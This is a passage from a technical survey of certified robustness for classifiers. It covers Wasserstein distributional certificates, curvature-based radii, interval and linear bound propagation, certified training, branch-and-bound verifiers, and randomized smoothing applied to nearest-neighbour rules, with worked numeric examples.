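The same three authors soon replaced the gradient bound with a new relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth, presented in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) proves that this certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explains why it is usually too conservative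 for several hidden layers.

### A budget shared among all inputs

Sinha and colleagues instead certify an upper bound on the average loss when the data distribution shifts slightly. The loss ℓ(z) is the number that training is meant to reduce, where z is an input together with its label. An adversary can move an example from z₀ to z at a cost c(z, z₀), which is taken here to be half the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs and is infinite if the label changes. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other, and the adversary can shift the data distribution by a distance of at most ρ.

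With ρ = 0.01, the adversary could move every input by 0.14, or move 1% of them by 1.4 and leave the rest unchanged. A limit on the average loss therefore doesn't give any particular input a certified radius. It does cover the case in which every input moves at a cost of at most ρ, but it limits only the average loss in that case and doesn't identify which inputs are safe.

Nobody can search through all nearby distributions one by one. Sinha and colleagues instead charge the adversary a price γ for each unit of cost, which gives a separate problem for each input:

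φ(z₀) = sup_z {ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀)}.

A duality theorem links the two problems. The highest average loss within distance ρ equals the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of γρ plus the average of φ. Any single γ therefore gives a valid upper bound, which serves as the certificate. This bound applies directly to a given set of test inputs. Extending it from the training data to the population they were drawn from adds an error term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use.

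If the search for the maximum in φ stops at a lower peak, the computed φ is too small and the certificate may be false.

### When the inner problem has a single peak

If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant L, the loss can bend upwards at a rate of at most L. Subtracting the penalty adds a downward bend of exactly γ. If γ is larger than L, the difference bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least γ − L. This makes it strongly concave, so it has one peak, which gradient ascent (repeatedly stepping uphill) finds quickly from any starting point.

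For example, the slope of ℓ(z) = z² changes by 2 per unit. If the adversary starts from z₀ = 1 with γ = 4, it maximises z² − 2(z − 1)², which has a single peak of 2 at z = 2. With γ = 1, it maximises z² − ½(z − 1)², which grows without limit. The square function has no Lipschitz constant, so a bound on how fast the slope changes is a different requirement from the one behind margin certificates.

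Now suppose the loss is a step function that is 0 for z < 0 and 1 for z ≥ 0, with z₀ = −0.1 and γ = 100. The adversary gets 0 by staying at z₀ and 1 − 50 · 0.1² = 0.5 by moving to zero, so φ is 0.5. Gradient ascent from z₀ never moves, because the slope there is zero, so it returns 0 instead of 0.5.

Increasing the penalty γ does not make the problem concave. A concave function's value at the midpoint of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. The step's values at −2δ and 0 average ½, but its value at the midpoint is 0, which is ½ too low. The penalty term makes up only γδ²/2, which is less than ½ whenever δ is below 1/√γ, so for any γ, points close enough to the jump break the condition.

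| Loss | Largest slope | γ that guarantees strong concavity |
|---|---|---|
| z² | No limit | Above 2 |
| Sigmoid of z | 0.25 | Above about 0.1 |
| Sigmoid of 10z | 2.5 | Above about 9.6 |
| Sigmoid of 100z | 25 | Above about 960 |
| ReLU | 1 | None |
| Step | No limit, because it jumps | None |

As the sigmoids get steeper, they approach a step function, and the penalty needed on moving inputs grows with the square of the steepness. Under a higher penalty, the adversary moves inputs less, so the certificate is tight only for smaller shifts.

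The concavity argument does not cover ReLU networks because the ReLU has a kink at zero, but the gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues does cover them. Sinha and colleagues also show, building on work by Katz and colleagues, that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They recommend smooth activations such as the ELU, which equals the ReLU for positive inputs and curves down towards −1 for negative ones.

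On MNIST, their ELU network kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty for changing an image, to allow larger changes, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them. They say that for large changes the method becomes a heuristic like any other. Strong concavity on 98% of the images still leaves a gap in the guarantee, and closing it requires a proven bound on the curvature of the whole network. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, object that such bounds are practical only for small networks.

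### Keeping the curvature bound

Singla and Feizi later used a bound on how fast the gradient changes to certify single inputs. They look for the closest point on the decision boundary by minimising half the squared distance plus a multiple of the margin. If the multiple is small enough, the distance term outweighs the margin's curvature and the problem is convex. When the solution lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example. They report that this happened for 44% of cases on MNIST with a two-layer network and about 20% with four layers.

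Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula that needs no search. Suppose the winning class leads a rival by m, the gap has slope g at the input, and its gradient has Lipschitz constant L. After a move of length r, the gap is at least m − gr − Lr²/2. Setting this to zero gives the radius

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Lm)) / L,

and the smallest such r over all rivals is the certificate. With m = 0.5, g = 0.2 and L = 1, it is 0.82. If the gap's slope reaches 2 somewhere else, dividing the margin by this global limit gives only 0.25. But with L = 100 the curvature formula gives 0.10, so it helps only when the network bends gently. Entesari and colleagues compute L layer by layer and can penalise it during training.

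Another way to meet the condition is to add noise to the input. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a loss lies between 0 and B, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation s has a gradient with Lipschitz constant at most 2B/s². ReLU networks can therefore meet the condition, and the lemma also covers step functions. The guarantee then applies to the loss on noisy inputs.

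### Dropping it

Weber and colleagues need only a bounded loss and treat the classifier as a black box, so their method would work with a nearest-neighbour vote. It estimates the mean and variance of the loss from samples and scales to ImageNet. Its limitation is that it measures shifts by the Hellinger distance, which compares how much probability two distributions give to the same inputs. If every test image changes by one barely visible step, the old and new sets may have no images in common, which puts the distance at its maximum. The certificate therefore suits changes in how often each kind of input occurs, but gives no protection against small changes to every image.

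*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) keeps the Wasserstein distance but uses the step loss that counts errors. The duality formula still holds, even though this loss is not smooth. For a step, φ is 1 minus γ times the cost of reaching the nearest misclassified input, or zero if that is negative. In the example above, this cost was 0.005, which gives φ = 0.5 without any gradient. Smoothness was therefore needed to compute φ, not to make the formula valid.

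Suppose a classifier gets 100 equally weighted test inputs right, and the one closest to an error is 0.5 away. If the cost is plain distance and the budget is 0.001, then by Ho-Nguyen and Wright's result the worst-case error is 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, gets the same figure without requiring the loss to be Lipschitz or differentiable. Chu plots the largest rise in loss within each distance of the data and takes the lowest concave curve above the plot. Here the plot jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 0.5, so the concave curve rises in a straight line to that point, and its height at 0.001 is 0.002.

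Both calculations require the distance from an input to the nearest error. For a correctly classified input, this distance is the robustness radius, which is far easier to compute for the 1-NN rule than for a ReLU network.

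## Bounding the network's outputs layer by layer

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a photograph by at most ε in each pixel value. Layer by layer, it computes a range that contains every value the layer can take over that set. If the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the final range, the prediction is certified to be the same for every input in the set. The method does this without first limiting the slope or curvature of the scores.

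### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the two rules it needs. Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a list of constants b. If μ holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths, the outgoing intervals have

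μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. An activation function σ that never decreases, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, turns the interval [l, u] into [σ(l), σ(u)]. The whole computation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that computes the winning class's lead over its only rival:

lead = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3.

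At the input (0.5, 0.5) the lead is 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose an attacker can change each input number by up to 0.2.

1. Both inputs have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.2.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has midpoint 1 and half-width 0.4, so it lies in [0.6, 1.4]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has midpoint 0 and the same half-width, so it lies in [−0.4, 0.4].
3. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [0.6, 1.4] and [0, 0.4].
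4. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 1.4 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.1.

The lower end is negative, so the proof fails, although the lead never falls below 0.3. The first neuron reaches its minimum only when x₁ is 0.3, and the second reaches its maximum only when x₁ is 0.7. Intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs, so they allow both extremes at once.

For a general ε the lower end is 0.7 − 4ε, which is positive for any radius below 0.175. The true robustness radius is 0.35. Dividing the lead by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants for the ℓ∞ norm also gives 0.175, since both layers have a constant of 2. The radius from intervals is never smaller than the one from this product, because no layer widens an interval by more than its Lipschitz constant. It can be larger when a ReLU's input stays negative, since the ReLU then outputs zero and passes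 no change on.

### Lines instead of boxes

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, keep track of how the neurons depend on one another. If a ReLU's input z stays on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. If z ranges over [l, u] with zero in between, they replace the ReLU's bent graph with the triangle around it. The output is then any number that is at least 0, at least z, and at most

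u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. With every ReLU replaced in this way, finding the smallest possible lead is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

In the example, the first neuron is always active and the second is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2. Substituting this gives

lead ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

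When both inputs are at least 0.3, the right-hand side is at least 0.1, so the proof now succeeds. The largest radius it can certify rises from 0.175 to 0.233.

Solving a linear program for every image and every rival class would take far too long. Like Raghunathan and colleagues, Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, where any permitted solution gives a valid bound. They show that the dual can be written as a network much like the one that computes gradients during ordinary training, so a single backward pass gives a bound. The method also requires l and u for every hidden neuron. Computing these in the same way, one layer at a time, is the slowest part.

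On MNIST with ε = 0.1, their convolutional network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered test images. A strong attack raised the error to 4.11%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 5.82%. Raghunathan and colleagues' bound for a smaller network was 35%. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

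*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which bounds each activation function with one line above and one below. For the ReLU, the upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is either 0 or z, whichever leaves less area between the lines. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, until only the inputs remain. The smallest value of the resulting linear expression has a simple formula. An earlier method required the two lines to be parallel, and choosing the lower line separately made certificates up to 26% larger. The same procedure works for the sigmoid, given suitable lines. For a network of more than 10,000 neurons, computing a certificate took about a minute on one processor core.

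### Training against the worst case

These bounds are usually useless for ordinary networks. Wong and Kolter's method could not rule out an error of 100% for a normally trained MNIST network. The remedy is again to include the bound in the training loss.

For each training image, the program gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every rival its highest. It then computes the usual loss from these worst-case scores. Because the bounds are valid, the result is at least as high as the loss that any attack within ε could cause. With two classes, a standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)). In the example it is 0.40 at the input itself and 0.74 at the interval bound of −0.1. Gowal and colleagues minimise

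κ · (loss at the input) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and gradually lowers it, typically to 1/2. Meanwhile, ε rises from zero to its target, a step found necessary for stable training.

Gowal and colleagues used intervals, the loosest bounds available, and still beat the best previous results from more precise methods. The certified limit on the error fell from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They explain that training adapts the weights until the interval bounds are nearly tight, so the bounds can be loose on an arbitrary network but nearly tight on one trained for the purpose. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, their certified robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 was only 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for always giving the same answer.

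### What the bounds assume

The argument does not require the network to be differentiable, so it also applies to networks with ReLUs. The bounds are valid as long as each layer has a computable range that contains all its possible outputs.

A step function's output range can also be bounded correctly, but the bound may not shrink with the input set. If a neuron's input lies between −ε and ε, a ReLU's output lies between 0 and ε. The output of a step at zero ranges from 0 to 1 however small ε is, and that whole range passes to the next layer. For a small radius to have a small effect, a layer's output range has to narrow to a single value as its input set narrows to a point, which means the layer must be continuous.

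Away from the jump, a step is easier to bound than a ReLU. If its input is 0.05 and can change by at most 0.04, the output is exactly 1. But once the input can change by more than 0.05, the range widens to [0, 1] all at once. A network made of steps could still have certificates, up to the point where enough neurons might flip to overturn the answer. (Interval methods for k-NN votes have to deal with the same kind of jump.)

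Training also requires the bounds to have useful gradients with respect to the weights. When a step function's output interval is [0, 1], both ends have zero gradient, because a slight change to the weights doesn't move them. With a ReLU, the ends move with the weights. This kind of smoothness concerns how the loss changes with the weights while the image stays fixed, whereas a margin certificate relies on smoothness with respect to the image.

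### Why tighter bounds can train worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five kinds of bound and found that none of the tighter ones consistently beat intervals for training, even though tighter bounds let a verifier certify more images on a given network. The table shows the results for a convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The paper measured tightness by how many images each method could certify on one ordinarily trained network across a range of radii.

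| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified robust accuracy | Loss continuous in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes |
| hBox, which uses intervals only for ReLUs that could switch | 1.76 | 83.7% | No |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% | No |
| Wong and Kolter's bounds | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No |

The hBox bounds are provably tighter than interval bounds on every network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would give at least as high a certified accuracy as training with intervals, so hBox's lower certified accuracy in practice must come from the optimiser failing to find good weights.

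Training can go wrong even with a single neuron. Let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is the weight to be trained. For every w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, chosen by comparing the two ends of the neuron's input range. When w is at or below zero, the line is 0 and the bound on the output is 1. When w is just above zero, the line is x + w and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero. At w = 0.1, following the gradient raises w, which improves the bound slowly, although lowering w by 0.1 would restore the bound to 1.

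The bound is valid on both sides of the jump, so the problem only affects training. A certificate for the finished network doesn't depend on what would happen if the weights changed.

Wong and Kolter's bounds are continuous in the weights, so jumps cannot explain their poor result. Jovanović and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity. When the first layer's weights move along a line, the interval bounds are piecewise linear. Wong and Kolter's bounds, like CROWN's, are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. With two hidden layers and 100 values in each layer, the degree can reach 60,000. A loss built from such bounds can have many poor local optima where the optimiser gets stuck. But the degree is a worst-case figure and doesn't measure how rugged the loss is in practice.

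Comparing existing methods cannot isolate the cause, because they differ in several ways at once. A better test started from deliberately widened intervals, which in one setting trained a network to 73.4% certified accuracy. A strictly tighter version with a great many artificial jumps reached only 11.3%, about the same as guessing. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, better than the continuous original. So jumps can ruin training, but a few of them may matter less than the extra tightness.

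In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues tried to remove the jumps by averaging the loss over random noise added to the weights. In the one-neuron example, this turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope. They prove that the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable under mild conditions. The noise is added only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary one.

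Their more faithful method estimates the gradient from the losses of 256 slightly altered copies of the network. With a small network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 36.7% to 39.0%, above the 37.7% for ordinary interval training. At ε = 8/255, CROWN with noise reached 22.2% despite its tighter bounds, below the 25.7% for ordinary interval training.

A method that needs less computation averages the gradients of two altered copies. On a larger five-layer network at 2/255, it reached 59.3%, three points more than the best interval-based method that Balauca and colleagues tested on the same network. Evaluating CROWN bounds on the seven-layer network that most researchers use still took too much computation. Balauca and colleagues also say that nobody knows whether jumps, steepness and sensitivity are the whole explanation.

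Most of the leading methods still train with interval bounds, but apply them less strictly. SABR first attacks the image, then applies interval bounds only to a small box around the attacked version. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss. These losses are no longer upper limits on the damage an attacker can do, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

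### Splitting into linear cases

The verifier for that job is usually complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves robustness at the given radius or finds a counterexample. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks rely on these networks being piecewise linear. Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network linear on the corresponding region, so its minimum there is easy to find.

In the two-neuron example, only the second ReLU can switch, so there are two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.3. If x₁ ≤ x₂, it is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. Both are at least 0.3 over the attacker's range. This is the exact minimum, which the interval and linear bounds missed.

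With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, and no known method is fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a small network can encode 3-SAT, which asks whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or c". No polynomial-time algorithm is known for 3-SAT. In the encoding, inputs between 0 and 1 stand for the variables. A single neuron can check "a or b or c", because ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if at least one of the three is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out values in between. Such a network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so a limit on slope makes some valid certificate easy to compute, but not the exact answer.

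In practice, many of the ReLUs never need splitting. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools could handle 10 to 20 hidden neurons. They proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is far enough away, the network always outputs the advice that there is no conflict. Exhaustive search can also find adversarial examples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after an attack of 200 steps with 10 restarts. A complete search found an altered version within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

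Modern verifiers combine splitting with bound propagation in a method called branch and bound. They first compute a quick linear bound. If that fails, they split a ReLU into its two cases and bound each case again. The best-known such program, α,β-CROWN, extends CROWN by adjusting the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU from below, since any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. It also uses the conditions from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, when it computes the new bounds.

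This approach does not need continuity. A step function is also piecewise linear, with one piece below zero and another from zero upward, so a verifier could split it as it does a ReLU. However, the verifier would lose the quick bound that settles most cases before any splitting, because the step's output can still jump by 1 over a range that includes zero.

### Certified training and verification in 2026

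*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) put the main training methods into one library and tuned them all in the same way. Most methods improved on their published results, and the advantage of newer methods over plain interval training shrank. The table compares networks trained with two of these methods with networks from a 2026 verification competition. All the networks are convolutional and have seven layers. Each cell gives the share of unaltered images classified correctly, followed by certified robust accuracy.

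| Test set and largest change to each pixel value | Intervals, tuned by Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 83.5% / 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 57.2% / 35.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 36.0% / 27.7% | 41.2% / 27.8% |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network classifies 91.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Newer methods have improved both figures considerably at 2/255, but certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely risen, from 32.0% in Gowal and colleagues' 2018 result to 35.5% for the 2026 competition network.

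The Lipschitz networks described earlier certify a Euclidean radius, so their results can't be compared directly with those of interval training. But changing every value of a CIFAR image by 2/255 is a Euclidean change of about 111/255. At the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, LipNeXt certified 55.8% of images at best. Training against intervals gives a better guarantee for small changes to every pixel value, while the Euclidean certificate also covers larger changes to a few values.

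In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to ranking methods by a single pair of accuracy figures, since each method can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy. They searched for the best combinations of the two that each method could reach. At the smaller radii, SABR gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even plain interval training produced some of the best combinations overall.

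They also criticise the common practice of tuning the training settings on the test images, which they followed in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method they tested did worse on the test set. Published figures for certified training therefore probably somewhat overstate performance on new images, though the certificates for the individual test images are unaffected.

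Verification is still slow. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six networks trained for certification, with 10,000 test images each. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. For a wider network trained for a radius of 2/255, 14.3% of images remained undecided, so its certified robust accuracy is 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%.

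The competition included 60 cases from these networks, 18 of which α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle. It settled 38 of them, more than any other tool, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. It also won overall with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by instructing an AI.

Verifiers can have bugs, so one set of test problems encodes logic puzzles with known answers. Over the main part of the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They hope eventually to require any tool that declares a network robust to provide a proof that another program can check.

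## Randomized smoothing: adding noise to make any classifier's vote smooth

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. Averaging over the noise gives each class a score that changes gradually even where the original classifier's answers jump, so the method applies to a nearest-neighbour vote as well as to a network. It does not require the weights of every layer, as bound propagation does, or scores with a known limit on slope, as a margin certificate does.

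Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues then enlarged the radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the best possible radius for Gaussian noise.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The method starts from any base classifier f. Let ε be Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in each input value. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often under this noise:

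g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class A, and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ(z) gives the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ(1) = 0.841, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer under every change of Euclidean size less than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

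For the proof, suppose an attacker moves the input a distance r.

1. The inputs that f labels A form a fixed region. The attacker only moves the centre of the noise.
2. The move makes points ahead of the input more likely and points behind it less likely, and the effect grows steadily with distance along the line of the move. Class A therefore loses the most if its region consists of the points furthest back. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, the worst region with probability p_A is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
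3. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the original input. The move brings the input r closer to it, which lowers A's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). With a region of any other shape, A keeps at least this much.
4. By the same argument, no rival can rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, which means as long as r is less than R.

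With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.73. Many programs estimate only p_A and assume the worst for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the simpler formula certifies nothing when p_A is at most one half, but the full formula can still give a positive radius. If p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.15 and σ = 1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.46.

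The proof works for every classifier whose answers have well-defined probabilities under the noise. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee from p_A and p_B alone. For any change to the input larger than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that changes its answer.

### A slope limit for every base classifier

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius in the form of a margin certificate. Let p(x) be the probability of a given class under noise centred at x. The paper proves that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

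The proof finds the steepest slope that p can have at each value of p. A flat boundary again gives the steepest slope, which is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5 but only 0.027/σ at p = 0.99. Applying Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 just enough to make the maximum slope 1/σ everywhere.

The values Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can now serve as scores. When the input moves by a distance r, the winner's score falls and a rival's rises by at most r/σ each, so the certified radius is σ/2 times the margin. This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

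Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on the slope of p itself, √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. Dividing the gap between the two probabilities by twice this bound gives a valid certified radius of at most 0.63σ. The radius from the inverse normal, by contrast, grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

Most other neural-network certificates require a network that is already smooth enough. Randomized smoothing creates the smoothness by adding noise, as does the distributional guarantee of Yang, Xiang and colleagues. For example, the noise turns a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 into the S-shaped curve Φ(x/σ), which is smooth in all three senses and has a slope of at most 0.4/σ.

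### Nearest neighbours with a flat boundary

Suppose a 1-NN classifier stores two training points, −1 with the label "cat" and +1 with the label "dog", so its boundary is at 0. At the input 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the answer stays "dog" unless the noise is below −0.5, which is one standard deviation below the mean. The probability of "dog" is therefore Φ(1) = 0.841, and the certified radius is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 0.5, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

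The choice of σ does not change the certified radius here. With σ = 0.25, the probability rises to Φ(2) = 0.977 and the radius is 0.25 · 2, again 0.5. This holds in any number of dimensions because the boundary between two stored points is their bisector, which is flat. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its answers unchanged and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

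### Nearest neighbours with an island

This agreement ends when the boundary is curved or in several pieces. Suppose the classifier stores "dog" at −1, "cat" at 0 and "dog" at +1. 1-NN returns "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5 and "dog" elsewhere. The table compares this rule with its smoothed version.

| Input | σ | 1-NN answer | Distance to the 1-NN boundary | Smoothed answer and its probability | Certificate |
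|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | cat | 0.5 | cat, 0.683 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | cat | 0.5 | dog, 0.617 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | dog | 0.5 | dog, 0.758 | 0.70 |

In the first row, both rules output "cat", but the certified radius is less than half the distance to the 1-NN boundary. It is also well below the smoothed rule's actual robustness radius of about 0.47, because the formula is computed for the worst region with probability 0.683. That region is a half-line, while the real one is an interval.

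With σ = 1, the noise usually moves the input off the island. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts "dog" everywhere, even at the training point labelled "cat", where it has a certificate for that prediction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as removing jagged regions of the boundary, and in this example it removes the whole "cat" class.

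The last row shows the most dangerous mistake, which is applying the certificate to the original 1-NN rule when it is valid only for the smoothed rule. Both rules output "dog" at the input 1, and the certificate is 0.70, but the original rule switches to "cat" after a move of just over 0.5.

A smaller σ keeps the two rules closer together, but it also limits the radius. One could instead use the known shape of the cells. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows that knowing the type of base classifier can give larger certificates than the general formula. Its example is the decision tree, which is also a step function.

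With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has length about 28, many times any useful radius. This harms k-NN less than its size suggests, because the squared length of the noise adds equally to the squared distance to every stored point and so doesn't affect their ranking. The noise can change which of two stored points is closer only through its component along the line joining them, which has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. But 50,000 stored images form a great many pairs, and the noise may reverse the order of any of them.

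### Estimating the probabilities

In one dimension, Φ gives the probabilities exactly. For a network, or for k-NN with many stored images, there is no simple formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent answer as the candidate A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the answer is A.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit on p_A that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
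4. If the limit is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

In the example with two stored points, 100,000 samples would typically give a radius of about 0.49 instead of 0.5, and 1,000 samples about 0.43.

The guarantee is probabilistic. Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most ten. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is 3.2σ.

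Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, on one graphics processor of the time. For a k-NN classifier that stores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a direct search would compute five billion distances per certificate.

Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 samples it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the program abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

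The program must count every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies classifiers that discard unsuitable copies, such as those with low confidence, and take the vote among the rest. In one of its examples, σ is 1 and the classifier discards every copy between −1 and 1, then gives one label to copies below −1 and another to copies above 1. At the input −0.1, the first label gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula converts these vote shares into a radius of 0.19, but the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

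The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. Dividing by all the copies drawn, including the discarded ones, gives probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136 and a radius of exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues prove that this correction is always valid and the ordinary formula remains safe if the region of accepted copies is convex. A k-NN program that discarded noisy copies with tied or narrow votes would need the same correction.

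### Smoothing k-NN without sampling

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a smoothed k-NN classifier exactly, but adds the noise to the training data. It defends against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training examples and changes their labels so that a model trained on them gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears.

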